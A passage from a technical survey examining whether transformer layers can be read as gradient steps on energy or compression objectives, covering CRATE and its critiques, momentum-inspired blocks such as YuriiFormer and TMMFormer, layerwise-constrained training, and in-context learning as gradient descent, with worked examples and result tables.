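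The larger symmetric network can imitate the trained one because its slots keep count of the layers. The trained network has no such slots, so the energy depends on values that the trained network never computes. The construction shows that some symmetric network has the same outputs, which supports the design claim. It counts against the descriptive claim, because a larger network is needed only if the trained network's own weights do not meet the conditions.

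Small symmetric networks can also learn some tasks without this enlargement. Li trained two-layer, attention-only networks to continue sequences by finding earlier occurrences of a token, and penalised the antisymmetric part of every query-key product until it almost disappeared. These networks became as good at the task as unconstrained ones but learned it more slowly. With learned position vectors, the ability appeared after 1,740 training steps instead of 600, and with rotary positions it took about 1.7 times as long to appear. Li concludes that the unconstrained networks with learned position vectors had found an antisymmetric solution, which was much easier to reach than the symmetric one.

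## CRATE: attention derived from data compression

Most of the energy functions discussed so far came from starting with attention and looking for a function it might lower. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) instead starts with an objective for a good set of token vectors. It then turns the steps of an algorithm for optimising that objective into layers, which resemble a transformer's. The resulting network, CRATE (short for "coding rate transformer"), popularised the term "white-box transformer".

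Yu and colleagues designed and tested CRATE, but they also describe existing transformers, writing that the standard transformer block "can be derived" from their objective.

### The coding rate

The objective treats learning as compression. Let Z be a matrix with one token per column, for N tokens of d numbers each, and let ε be the error one is willing to accept when storing them. The coding rate estimates how many bits the storage takes:

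R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/Nε²) ZZ')

The formula treats the tokens as draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. A determinant is the product of a matrix's eigenvalues, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each principal direction of the tokens. The term is zero if every token has a zero component in that direction, and it grows as the components get larger.

Yu and colleagues want the tokens to end up close to a few low-dimensional subspaces. Subspace k has a learned basis Uₖ with p perpendicular columns of length one, and Zₖ = Uₖ'Z holds the tokens' coordinates within it. The compression cost is the sum of the coding rates inside the subspaces:

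Rᶜ(Z) = ½ Σₖ log det(I + γZₖZₖ'), with γ = p/(Nε²)

The full objective, called sparse rate reduction, is to maximise

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

where ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries. The tokens should spread out overall (high R), take few bits within the subspaces (low Rᶜ) and have many zeros.

For a small example, take two tokens in the plane, use the two axes as the subspaces, and set ε² = ½, so that γ = 1. With natural logarithms, the terms are

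| Tokens | R | Rᶜ | R − Rᶜ | Nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71), twice | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 4 |

The score is highest when the two tokens lie on different axes. It is lower when they share an axis, because they are no longer spread out, and lowest when both lie between the axes.

### Attention as a compression step

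To lower Rᶜ, a layer can take a step against its gradient, which is

∇Rᶜ = γ Σₖ UₖZₖ(I + γZₖ'Zₖ)⁻¹

Each column of Zₖ(I + γZₖ'Zₖ)⁻¹ is, up to scale, the residual from regressing one projected token on the others. A gradient step removes part of this residual.

The inverse is expensive to compute, so Yu and colleagues keep only the first two terms of its series expansion, I − γZₖ'Zₖ:

∇Rᶜ ≈ γ Σₖ UₖZₖ − γ² Σₖ UₖZₖ(Zₖ'Zₖ)

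The matrix Zₖ'Zₖ contains the dot products between projected tokens. These are attention affinities in which Uₖ' is both the query and the key matrix. Yu and colleagues replace the matrix with its softmax, arguing that only tokens from the same subspace should help to compress one another. This is more of a design decision than an approximation, since dot products can be negative or very large and softmax weights cannot. Finally, if the subspaces are perpendicular and together fill the whole space, Σₖ UₖZₖ is simply Z. A gradient step of size κ then becomes

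Z ← (1 − κγ)Z + κγ MSSA(Z)

MSSA(Z) = γ Σₖ UₖZₖ softmax(Zₖ'Zₖ)

In each head of multi-head subspace self-attention (MSSA), a single matrix serves as query, key and value, and its transpose maps the result back to the full space. The query-key product UₖUₖ' is therefore symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. No head in O'Desky's survey of trained language models met this condition.

Yu and colleagues also derive a similar formula from denoising. Suppose a single token lies on one of several subspaces, with a little Gaussian noise added. The best estimate of the clean token is roughly a weighted sum of its projections onto the subspaces, with softmax weights that favour longer projections. But the softmax runs over the heads, and there is only one token, so this argument does not explain why tokens exchange information.

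### The feed-forward layer as sparse coding

Two terms of the objective remain, the overall spread R and the sparsity penalty. The gradient of R also contains an inverse, and Yu and colleagues sidestep it. They introduce a square dictionary M with nearly perpendicular columns and look for sparse codes that reproduce the tokens when multiplied by M. Such a multiplication is almost a rotation, and rotations leave the coding rate unchanged, so the tokens can become sparser without losing their spread. One step of ISTA, restricted to non-negative codes, gives the layer

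Z ← ReLU(Z + ηM'(Z − MZ) − ηλ)

where η is the step size and the layer subtracts ηλ from every entry.

No step in the network actively raises R. The design relies on the dictionary to preserve the tokens' existing spread. Yu and colleagues describe this part of the argument as "high-level and heuristic". Their appendix derives a similar layer from R, but only for tokens that are already perpendicular to one another.

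Each layer of CRATE has its own subspaces and dictionary, so the compression cost changes from layer to layer, as the smoothness penalty does in Do and colleagues' image network. Lowering one layer's cost therefore does not guarantee a lower cost in the next.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

Yu and colleagues trained four sizes of CRATE on ImageNet for 150 epochs and compared them with two sizes of ViT, the standard vision transformer. They fine-tuned the same models for the other datasets.

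| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Oxford Pets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.09 | 66.7 | 78.9 | 81.4 |
| CRATE-Small | 13.12 | 69.2 | 81.0 | 84.9 |
| CRATE-Base | 22.80 | 70.8 | 82.7 | 85.3 |
| CRATE-Large | 77.64 | 71.3 | 83.6 | 87.4 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.72 | 71.5 | 81.8 | 88.5 |
| ViT-Small | 22.05 | 72.4 | 83.2 | 88.6 |

The CRATE paper concludes that CRATE performs similarly to a ViT of similar size. CRATE-Base comes within 1.6 points of ViT-Small on ImageNet, but the gap between the smallest models is 4.8 points. The smallest ViT also beats the largest CRATE, which has more than 13 times as many parameters.

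The ViT scores are themselves low. DeiT-S, the baseline in Choi and colleagues' filter experiments, has the same architecture as ViT-Small but a stronger training recipe, and it reached 79.8%. In the longer version of the CRATE paper, CRATE-Base reaches about the same accuracy, 79.5%, but with pre-training on the much larger ImageNet-21K.

### Measurements inside the network

Yu and colleagues argue that a white-box design lets people check whether each layer works as designed. They passed 1,000 ImageNet images through a trained CRATE-Small, computed Rᶜ after the attention step of every layer, and counted the nonzero entries after every feed-forward step. Both fell with depth "in most cases". The count of nonzero entries rose in the last layer, which they attribute to the classifier that follows it. Models with more training lowered both measures more effectively than untrained ones. The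 learned subspaces were also roughly perpendicular, as the derivation assumes, and more so in deeper layers.

The drop in Rᶜ is weaker evidence than it seems that the attention step compresses the tokens. Between one measurement and the next, the tokens pass through both an attention step and a feed-forward step, and the subspaces used to compute Rᶜ also change. The feed-forward step could be doing all the compressing. A direct test would compute Rᶜ immediately before and after an attention step, using the same subspaces both times.

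### The missing term

That is the test Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, carried out. They had noticed a problem in the formula for the finished layer. Yu and colleagues give the attention step of CRATE as

Z ← Z + MSSA(Z)

This keeps the attention part of the approximate gradient and leaves out the other part, γ Σₖ UₖZₖ, which comes from the first-order term of the cost. A single number is enough to see the effect. With one token, one dimension and γ = 1, the cost is ½ log(1 + z²) and its gradient is z/(1 + z²), or approximately z − z³. Starting from z = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, the possible updates are

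| Gradient used | New z | New cost (0.112 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| exact, z/(1 + z²) | 0.46 | 0.096 |
| two terms, z − z³ | 0.4625 | 0.097 |
| truncated, −z³ | 0.5125 | 0.117 |

The term z shrinks the number. The term −z³ only corrects for shrinking it too much, so by itself it increases both the number and the loss.

Hu and colleagues confirmed this in a stack of 12 attention steps without feed-forward layers. They used 196 random tokens of 384 numbers each, six heads with random perpendicular bases, and γ = 1. The compression term was higher after every layer than before it, whereas steps along the exact gradient lowered it, as expected. They conclude that the attention step "secretly maximizes" the quantity it was designed to minimise.

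### Where the term goes missing

The derivation in the appendix of the CRATE paper keeps the first-order term, as the shrinking factor (1 − κγ) in front of Z, although Hu and colleagues trace the problem to that derivation. The factor also appears in the paper's main text and in the longer version. Yu and colleagues drop it only when they combine the two steps into a finished layer, and they don't explain why.

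Restoring the shrinking factor still matters when the softmax is included. In a head with one dimension and two tokens at 1 and −1, again with γ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the softmax average for each token is 0.76 times the token's value. A step with the factor therefore moves the tokens to ±0.976 and lowers the cost from 0.549 to 0.533. Without the factor, the step moves them to ±1.076 and raises the cost to 0.599.

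However, the two-term approximation is accurate only for small values. At z = 2, for example, the exact gradient is 0.4 but the two-term version is 2 − 8 = −6, so a step of 0.1 leads to 2.6 instead of 1.96. When Hu and colleagues kept both terms but left out the softmax, the quantity being minimised still rose in their 12-layer test. If the random entries in that test had variance 1, the nonzero eigenvalues of Zₖ'Zₖ would start out between about 36 and 484, but the expansion requires them to be below 1. The softmax avoids such extreme steps because its weights never exceed 1. None of the five updates Hu and colleagues tested was the step Yu and colleagues derived, which combines the softmax with the shrinking factor.

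Layer normalisation makes the finished network harder to judge. Z + MSSA(Z) is exactly twice the derived step with κγ = ½, and CRATE's code normalises each token before the feed-forward step, which would cancel the factor of two. In practice the match is not exact, because the attention step works on normalised tokens while the residual connection carries the unnormalised ones. Even so, the tokens could grow in absolute terms, which raises Rᶜ, while moving closer together relative to their length. Hu and colleagues tested without normalisation, so their result is conclusive for the formula but not for the tokens that later layers of CRATE receive.

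### An output matrix outside the derivation

The released network also departs from the derivation in its attention step. Yu and colleagues replaced the output matrix γ[U₁, …, U_K] with a separate trained matrix because they found that this "largely speeds up" training. The new matrix can turn the update in any direction or reverse its sign, so neither the derivation nor the argument about the missing term determines whether the attention step in a trained CRATE raises or lowers the cost. The ImageNet scores above belong to this modified network.

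Hu and colleagues measured the effect of the change by training several variants on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images. One variant follows the published formula with tied matrices, another subtracts the attention term instead of adding it, and the others change the output matrix.

| Sign of attention term | Output matrix | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
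|---|---|---|---|---|
| plus | tied, as derived | 3.94 | 76.87 | 43.40 |
| minus | tied, as derived | 3.94 | 81.52 | 55.11 |
| plus | random and fixed | 3.94 | 80.73 | not given |
| plus | identity | 3.94 | 83.18 | not given |
| plus | tied, but transposed | 3.94 | 85.49 | 60.59 |
| plus | separately trained (CRATE) | 5.71 | 86.67 | 62.40 |

Of the six variants, the one closest to the published formula performs worst. Nearly 10 percentage points of CRATE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 come from the matrix that does not appear in the derivation. Transposing the tied matrix recovers most of this gain without extra parameters, but nobody has derived that version from the objective.

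Hu and colleagues regard the minus sign as the more faithful choice because subtracting the attention term does lower Rᶜ, and they suggest that its better accuracy connects the objective to performance. However, a random output matrix, which is not derived from any objective, gives most of the same gain, and this weakens their argument.

The sign also has the opposite meaning in the CRATE group's own work. Yu and colleagues built a decoder, which turns compressed tokens back into images, from layers of the form Z − MSSA(Z). They present the minus sign as a way to raise the compression cost and undo the encoder's work, but in both small examples above, subtracting the attention term lowers the cost.

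### The objective by layer and by epoch

Hu and colleagues also tracked the whole objective, λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ(Z) − R(Z), which should fall, in networks that include the feed-forward step. They computed it at every layer and at several points in training.

In all four untrained variants that Hu and colleagues tracked, including those with opposite signs, the measure fell almost steadily through the first nine of the twelve layers and then rose. The attention step therefore can't be the main reason for the fall, and they suspect that the ReLU in the feed-forward step also compresses the tokens. Because the weights were random, the network can't have learned this behaviour, and the same applies to the energy that Yang and colleagues measured in untrained transformers.

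During training, the measure rose at every layer except the last few layers of the tied plus-sign variant. Training for classification thus made the representations more useful but worse by the standard of the objective. Hu and colleagues suggest that the untrained networks compress too much and discard information, which training then restores.

This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that training improves compression and sparsity. Both results may be correct, because the two groups used different images and Hu and colleagues also included the overall spread R in their measure. But only this combined measure corresponds to the full objective.

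### Does the objective predict generalisation?

Networks with a lower value of the objective might still generalise better. To test this, Hu and colleagues trained 64 models on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes, learning rates, widths, dropout rates and variants of the attention step. They stopped each model at the same training loss and recorded its generalisation gap, the amount by which its validation loss exceeded its training loss. They compared the models' ranking by this gap with their ranking by the objective's average over layers.

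They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. For the narrower networks, the correlation was 0.445, meaning the rankings agreed on roughly 72% of pairs. This was the highest among more than 20 measures, slightly ahead of one based on the classifier's margin (0.415). For the wider networks it was 0.407, again the highest. Most of the agreement for the narrower networks came from comparing variants of the attention step, where the correlation was 0.714. It was slightly negative when comparing batch sizes.

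A correlation across models does not show that improving the objective would improve a network, although Hu and colleagues write of a "causal relationship". In a follow-up experiment, which is a better test, they added the last layer's objective to the training loss. Accuracy rose slightly in all eight comparisons. The tied plus-sign variant gained 0.74 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.13 on CIFAR-100, while CRATE gained 0.12 on each. Using the objective for a randomly chosen layer at each step instead lowered accuracy in all four variants.

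All these results are for CRATE and its relatives. Hu and colleagues point out that the measure isn't properly defined for an ordinary transformer, whose separate query, key and value matrices do not identify one subspace per head. This is a serious obstacle for the descriptive claim, because a researcher would have to choose the subspaces before checking whether the layers compress anything.

### Another reason for the plus sign

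Several members of the CRATE group have since justified the plus sign without relying on descent. In *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) keep the step Z + η MSSA(Z), remove the feed-forward layers, and measure a signal-to-noise ratio instead of the compression objective. In their model, each token is a signal in its own subspace plus weaker noise in the others. The ratio is the size of the tokens' component inside their subspace divided by the size of the component outside it.

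They prove that each layer multiplies this ratio by 1 + ητ, where τ is a constant between ½ and 1. This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' result, because the ratio can rise while the compression cost also rises. For example, if a token has a signal of 1 and noise of 0.2, and a layer multiplies only the signal by 1.5, the ratio rises from 5 to 7.5 and, with γ = 1, the compression cost rises from 0.37 to 0.61.

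The theorem holds only when the subspaces are perpendicular, the noise is small and the number of tokens is large. It also replaces the softmax with a thresholded version, which sets each weight above τ to τ and every other weight to zero. Since softmax weights sum to one and τ is greater than ½, each token has at most one nonzero weight per head. Under the theorem's assumptions, this is the token's weight on itself in the head for its own subspace. That head amplifies the token's signal, and the other heads add nothing. The theorem therefore describes tokens amplifying their own signals without exchanging information, although that exchange is the purpose of attention.

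Wang and colleagues used the ordinary softmax in their experiments. After pre-training on ImageNet-21K, their attention-only network reached 71.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.5% for CRATE. They call this result slightly worse and stress that their network has 22 million parameters while CRATE has 39 million. However, Yu and colleagues report only 22.8 million parameters for CRATE-Base. Feed-forward layers seem to matter a good deal for images.

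They also trained language models on OpenWebText and tested them, without further training, on other text, including LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | WikiText loss | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, one shared matrix per head | 102 | 4.65 | 0.25 |
| Attention only, one shared matrix per head | 182 | 4.22 | 0.29 |
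| Attention only, separate matrices | 122 | 4.19 | 0.38 |
| GPT-2 base | 124 | 4.13 | 0.40 |

Removing the feed-forward layers hurts performance only slightly here if the model can use the parameters elsewhere. Sharing one matrix per head hurts it more. The larger shared-matrix model does much worse on LAMBADA than the version with separate matrices, even though it has about 50% more parameters. The denoising theory requires the shared matrix, so it does not explain the strongest attention-only language model in the comparison.

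### Attention from token statistics

*Token Statistics Transformer* (2024) returns to gradient descent and derives a different layer from a new form of the compression objective. The layer does not compare pairs of tokens, so its computation grows linearly with the number of tokens instead of quadratically.

Zhou and Yang (2026) explain the step in *Structured Token Statistics Transformer*. Each head projects the tokens onto its subspace and estimates how strongly each token belongs there. For each coordinate, it then computes m, the average squared value over the tokens, weighted by membership. It multiplies the coordinate by c/(1 + cm), where c is a constant set by the coding precision, and subtracts a small multiple of the result from the token. Coordinates with a larger m get a smaller correction.

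For a single number with c = 1, the average m is z², so the correction is z/(1 + z²). The step takes 0.5 to 0.46, the same result as with the true gradient. This layer has the sign that descent requires, but it lacks the pairwise weights that made CRATE look like a transformer. The abstract of *Token Statistics Transformer* says that the layer "radically departs" from typical attention. The layer's success as a replacement for attention supports the design claim, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary attention compresses tokens in the same way.

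Zhou and Yang also show that, with memberships and projections held fixed, a small enough step lowers an upper bound on the compression cost within the subspaces. The cost itself is guaranteed to fall only if the bound equals it at the starting point. The guarantee does not cover recomputing the memberships, changing the projections from layer to layer, or adding normalisation and feed-forward layers. It also does not cover the independent output matrix that the practical implementation uses, as CRATE's does.

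The bound is loose when coordinates vary together, because the layer processes each coordinate separately. Suppose two coordinates each have an average square of 1 and the average of their product is 0.8. With c = 1, the bound is 0.69 and the true value is 0.61. Zhou and Yang tighten the bound by processing coordinates in small groups. With groups of two, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 86.42% to 86.81%, and perplexity on the text collection WikiText-2 fell from 326.09 to 318.91. Training took about twice as long on the images and one and a half times as long on the text. Each figure comes from one training run, which Zhou and Yang say is too little to establish an advantage.

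### Later versions and the question of the sign

The longer version of the original CRATE paper extends the design to language and to filling in hidden parts of images. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) uses a CRATE language model to look for neurons that people can interpret. CRATE-α, a larger vision model, changes the sparse-coding layer and the training recipe, according to *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026). That paper unrolls ADMM into a network made only of attention layers. *PRISM* (2026) derives another transformer from coding-rate reduction and presents it as a way to separate signal from noise.

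Much of this work keeps the original interpretation. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* still describes CRATE's attention as a step of gradient descent on the coding rate. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book that presents CRATE as its authors' own design, says that each layer "consistently decreases" the compression measure, a stronger claim than the "in most cases" used in 2023. *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR2 Objective* (2026) states that the gradient of the compression cost equals MSSA(Z). If that were literally true, gradient descent would subtract the attention term, but CRATE adds it.

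## Transformers modelled on faster optimisation methods

If each transformer block takes a plain gradient step on some energy function, a better optimisation method should suggest a better block. Plain gradient descent is slow when a function is much steeper in some directions than in others, and momentum methods speed it up by adding part of each step to the next. In January 2026, Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet applied this idea to language models in *YuriiFormer*, named after Yurii Nesterov, who published a well-known momentum method in 1983.

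### Adding momentum to a transformer block

Zimin and colleagues give each half of the block its own energy. Attention takes a step on an interaction energy, the sum of exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) over all pairs of tokens. The feed-forward layer takes a step on a potential energy, a sum of separate terms for each token. This layer computes W₂σ(W₁x + b), where W₁ and W₂ are its two matrices, b is a vector and σ is a function that acts on each entry. If v is a function whose derivative is σ, then adding up v over the entries of W₁x + b gives an energy with the gradient

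W₁'σ(W₁x + b)

The layer follows this gradient if W₂ is the transpose of W₁, as in the Energy Transformer. Zimin and colleagues leave W₂ free and treat it, like the value matrix in attention, as a trained modification of the gradient. Ordinary training doesn't enforce the conditions that would make either half of the block a true gradient step.

An ordinary block takes the attention step and then the feed-forward step. In the new block, each token also has a velocity, a second vector that accumulates past steps. With X for the tokens and V for their velocities, the updates are

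| Half of the block | Ordinary | With Nesterov momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | X ← X + Attn(X) | V ← βV + γ Attn(X + μV), then X ← X + V |
| Feed-forward | X ← X + FF(X) | V ← βV + γ FF(X + μV), then X ← X + V |

β sets how much of the old velocity remains, γ is the step size, and μ sets how far ahead of the current position the layer looks. Each layer learns these numbers separately for its two halves, and the network normalises the velocity after every update. With μ = 0, the rule becomes Polyak's 1964 heavy-ball method.

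Momentum also acts as an extra path between layers. If β = ½ and γ = 1, and we ignore normalisation, an attention layer's output is added to the tokens in full immediately, then at half strength in the feed-forward half of the block, at a quarter strength in the attention half of the next block, and so on. The total added approaches twice the layer's output, whereas an ordinary block adds the output only once.

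### Results on stories and web pages

Zimin and colleagues compared their networks with nanoGPT on OpenWebText and on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. The small models have 12 layers and the medium ones 24. They trained every version on the same batches in the same order, using 4.9 billion tokens for TinyStories and about 14.7 billion for OpenWebText. The table gives the lowest validation loss.

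| Block | TinyStories, small | OpenWebText, small | OpenWebText, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.106 | 2.990 | 2.758 |
| Polyak momentum | 1.083 | 2.925 | 2.705 |
| Nesterov momentum | 1.078 | 2.920 | 2.702 |
| Ordinary, both halves at once | 1.107 | 3.014 | 2.770 |
| Nesterov, both halves at once | 1.101 | 2.959 | 2.726 |

Nesterov momentum lowers the loss by 0.028 on TinyStories and by 0.070 and 0.056 on OpenWebText. For comparison, moving from the small ordinary model to the medium one, which has almost three times as many parameters, lowers it by 0.232. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, rises from 30.0% to 31.8% for the small model and from 35.5% to 36.8% for the medium one.

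The new block needs no additional attention or feed-forward computations, but the network needs a separate embedding table to look up each token's starting velocity. This table has 38.6 million parameters in the small model and 51.5 million in the medium one. The paper describes the models with and without momentum as "of the same size", but its reported totals of 124 and 354 million parameters exclude the table. With the table included, the small model with momentum is about 31% larger than its baseline.

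Some results don't depend on details that matter in optimisation theory. Polyak's method, which doesn't look ahead, comes within 0.005 of Nesterov's in all three tests. Another variant, which subtracts the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers instead of adding them, reached a loss of 1.080 on TinyStories, almost the same as Nesterov momentum. A low loss therefore doesn't show whether the layers move up or down the energy. Zimin and colleagues view optimisation algorithms as "design analogies rather than literal solvers".

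Two related projects have less experimental support. *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizer* (Ren, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) had already derived new attention layers from momentum, Nesterov's method and Newton's method. *SympFormer* (2026) derives an accelerated attention block from damped physical motion. It did better than an ordinary transformer on small datasets, but the paper notes that larger tests are still needed.

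### Which part of an optimiser helps?

*Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (Gai, Huang and Wu, May 2026) compared blocks based on several optimisers. Its best design, TMMFormer, follows the triple momentum method. It differs from YuriiFormer in moving the tokens by νV instead of V, where ν is another trained number. Other designs imitate Adam and Muon, two methods for training neural networks. Both methods use momentum and rescale each step. Adam divides each entry by its typical recent size, while Muon makes a matrix-shaped step equally strong in all its main directions.

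All the networks have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, like the small YuriiFormer. On OpenWebText, the ordinary transformer reached a loss of 3.008, YuriiFormer 2.941 and TMMFormer 2.934. A separate group thus reproduced nearly all of YuriiFormer's original gain. On TinyStories, TMMFormer beat YuriiFormer by only 0.003, about as much as results vary between random seeds. TMMFormer took about as long per training step as the ordinary transformer. Its advantage over the ordinary transformer on OpenWebText depends partly on the training method, since it fell from 0.074 to 0.041 when Gai and colleagues trained all parameters with AdamW, a version of Adam, instead of a mixture of Muon and AdamW.

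They then tested momentum and rescaling separately on OpenWebText:

| | No rescaling | Adam-style rescaling | Muon-style rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No momentum | 3.008 | 3.015 | 3.033 |
| Momentum | 2.945 | 2.991 | 3.010 |

Heavy-ball momentum provides about 85% of TMMFormer's gain, while rescaling raises the loss in every comparison. Gai and colleagues suggest that layer normalisation already balances the entries of each vector, so Adam's rescaling adds little. The researchers trained these models with Muon and AdamW, but blocks based on those methods did worse than a block based on heavy-ball momentum, which dates from 1964. This weakens the idea that a better optimiser gives a better block.

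The experiment also doesn't isolate momentum as cleanly as they say. By their description, all three networks in the momentum row have the extra embedding table for starting values and none of the three in the other row do, so the comparison can't separate the table's effect from that of momentum.

To check the effect of size, Gai and colleagues widened the ordinary transformer until it had about as many parameters as TMMFormer. On TinyStories, this closed 40% of the gap. An 18-layer version seems to have closed about 90% of it, but interruptions disrupted that run, and the researchers draw no conclusion from it. The 18-layer version also needs about 50% more computation.

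Neither control gives the ordinary transformer the same kind of extra parameters. Larger embedding tables can lower the loss without any momentum. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a report from the Qwen team, found that the loss kept falling as the team enlarged a table of vectors for short sequences of tokens, although accuracy on other tests levelled off. Gai and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effects of the velocity's motion and its embedding table would require a network with only one of them, and leave this to future work.

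### Does the theory of momentum carry over?

Gai and colleagues explain the gain with a simplified model in which all layers reduce the same quadratic function. If the function's curvature ranges from 1 to 100 depending on the direction, plain gradient descent with the best fixed step size is guaranteed to shrink the error by only 2% per step. With suitable momentum, the reduction per step eventually approaches 18%.

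The comparison assumes that the plain method uses the same step size in every layer, but a transformer has different weights in each layer and can learn different step sizes. If the only curvatures are 1 and 100, a plain step of size 1/100 followed by one of size 1 removes the error completely. The theorem also guarantees an advantage only for sufficiently deep networks. With the momentum coefficients from the proof and a starting velocity of zero, the momentum method has a larger worst-case error than plain gradient descent for the first 20 steps, and these networks have 12 layers.

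Their other explanation is that momentum models end training in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the parameters do less harm. The average curvature per parameter, in thousandths, is 0.316 for the ordinary transformer and 0.142 for TMMFormer. Part of this drop comes from TMMFormer having more parameters, since dividing the ordinary transformer's total curvature by TMMFormer's parameter count would give about 0.24. One of their experiments also counts against flatness as the cause of the lower loss, because training TMMFormer with a method that seeks out flat regions reduced its average curvature to 0.062 but raised its loss slightly, from 2.934 to 2.940.

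The momentum models forgot less of their original data when trained further on a different collection. On three unfamiliar text collections, TMMFormer's average perplexity was 7% lower than the ordinary transformer's, about the same as its advantage on OpenWebText itself.

### Extra streams without an optimiser

Other researchers add paths between layers for reasons unrelated to optimisation. In an ordinary transformer, every layer adds its output to a single running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Hyper-connections replace this stream with several parallel ones, and training determines how the layers read from them, write to them and mix them. *xHC* (2026) reports large gains from increasing the number of streams from one to four. According to *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026), frontier language models already use such designs, even though one common version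 increased training time by 7% to 27% in the paper's tests.

*Depth Memory* (2026) interprets these streams as a memory of what earlier layers computed. YuriiFormer's velocity is also a second stream that stores earlier outputs, so its benefit may come from memory and have nothing to do with faster descent. Different experiments would test the possible explanations:

| Possible source of the gain | Experiment | Result |
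|---|---|---|
| More parameters | Widen the ordinary transformer to the same size | Closes 40% of the gap on TinyStories |
| The second embedding table | Start all velocities at zero, or give the table to an ordinary transformer | Not run |
| A second stream | Let two streams mix freely, without the momentum rule | Not run |
| Faster descent on an energy | Tie the weights so that each half-block is a true gradient step, and see whether momentum then helps more | Not run |

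The experiment with tied weights matters most for the descriptive claim. Both groups kept ordinary trained attention and assumed that it supplies a gradient. If momentum helps because it speeds up descent, it should help at least as much when attention supplies a gradient by construction. Computing the energy after each layer would also show whether networks with momentum reach a given value sooner, but neither group reports this measurement.

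### Training each layer to make progress

The momentum designs don't require anything to decrease from one layer to the next. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, which Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro released in January 2026, adds this requirement during training. A shared output layer turns the vectors from every layer into a prediction, which has an average loss fₗ for layer l. The constraint is

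fₗ ≤ (1 − α) fₗ₋₁

With α = 0.2, a 24-layer network would reduce the loss to less than 0.5% of its starting value if every layer met the constraint.

To enforce the constraints, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues give each layer a multiplier λₗ and minimise

f_final + Σ λₗ (fₗ − (1 − α) fₗ₋₁)

After each batch, λₗ rises if layer l has broken its constraint, which increases the penalty for further violations, and falls towards zero if the layer has done better than required. A layer could also meet its constraint if the previous layer's predictions got worse, so the researchers set a limit on the loss after the first layer.

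They fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify film reviews. Without constraints, the loss stayed high until the last few layers and jumped at the 19th. With constraints, the average loss fell steadily from layer to layer, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was almost unchanged. The constrained model was also more robust to random noise in the token vectors. When the noise was 1.65 times as large as the normal variation in those vectors, accuracy was 65% without constraints and over 75% when each layer had to halve the loss.

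A similar pattern appeared with Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger language model. GPT-5, as the judge, preferred the constrained model's answers in 50% of comparisons without noise and about 70% with heavy noise. The effect was weaker on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

The results for removing noise from video are mixed. Across 105 combinations of network, depth, dataset and training noise, the constrained version had the lower average error in 74. In four others, training the constrained version failed, giving errors above 100, compared with 13 to 21 for the unconstrained version. For the network that follows Yang, Huang and Wipf's energy-based design, the constraints helped in 14 of 15 combinations with three layers, but in only 5 of 15 with seven.

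The need to impose descent is evidence against one version of the descriptive claim, in which each layer of an ordinary transformer brings the model closer to solving its task. It doesn't refute the energy accounts, because an energy of the token vectors can fall while the task loss rises. The measurement may also miss useful information in the middle layers of the unconstrained models, because their output layer was trained only on the final vectors.

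The experiments don't establish that descent causes the robustness either. The multipliers also train the intermediate layers to make good predictions, which might improve robustness by itself. A control could test this by putting a fixed weight on every layer's loss without requiring improvement between layers, but Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues compare their method only with training on the final output. Robustness increased with α, as they predicted, but a larger α also requires better predictions from the early layers.

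## Attention layers that take gradient steps on examples in the prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, after reading a few English words with their French translations, a model will often translate the next word too, although its weights have not changed. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that attention layers do this by training a small model on the examples while they process the prompt. Each layer would then reduce the small model's prediction error rather than an energy computed from the token vectors.

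### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose the prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the small model predicts wx from the input x, where w is a single weight. Its error on the examples is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

A gradient step of size η from the starting weight w₀ changes the weight by

Δw = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − w₀xᵢ) xᵢ

and changes the prediction for a new input q by

Δw · q = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − w₀xᵢ)(xᵢq)

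Each example contributes its current error multiplied by the product of its input xᵢ and the new input q (a dot product if the inputs are vectors). This is attention without the softmax, with q as the query, xᵢ as the key and the error as the value. Von Oswald and colleagues store each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) in one token. Their query and key matrices keep x and discard y, their value matrix computes w₀xᵢ − yᵢ, and an output matrix multiplies the sum by η/N.

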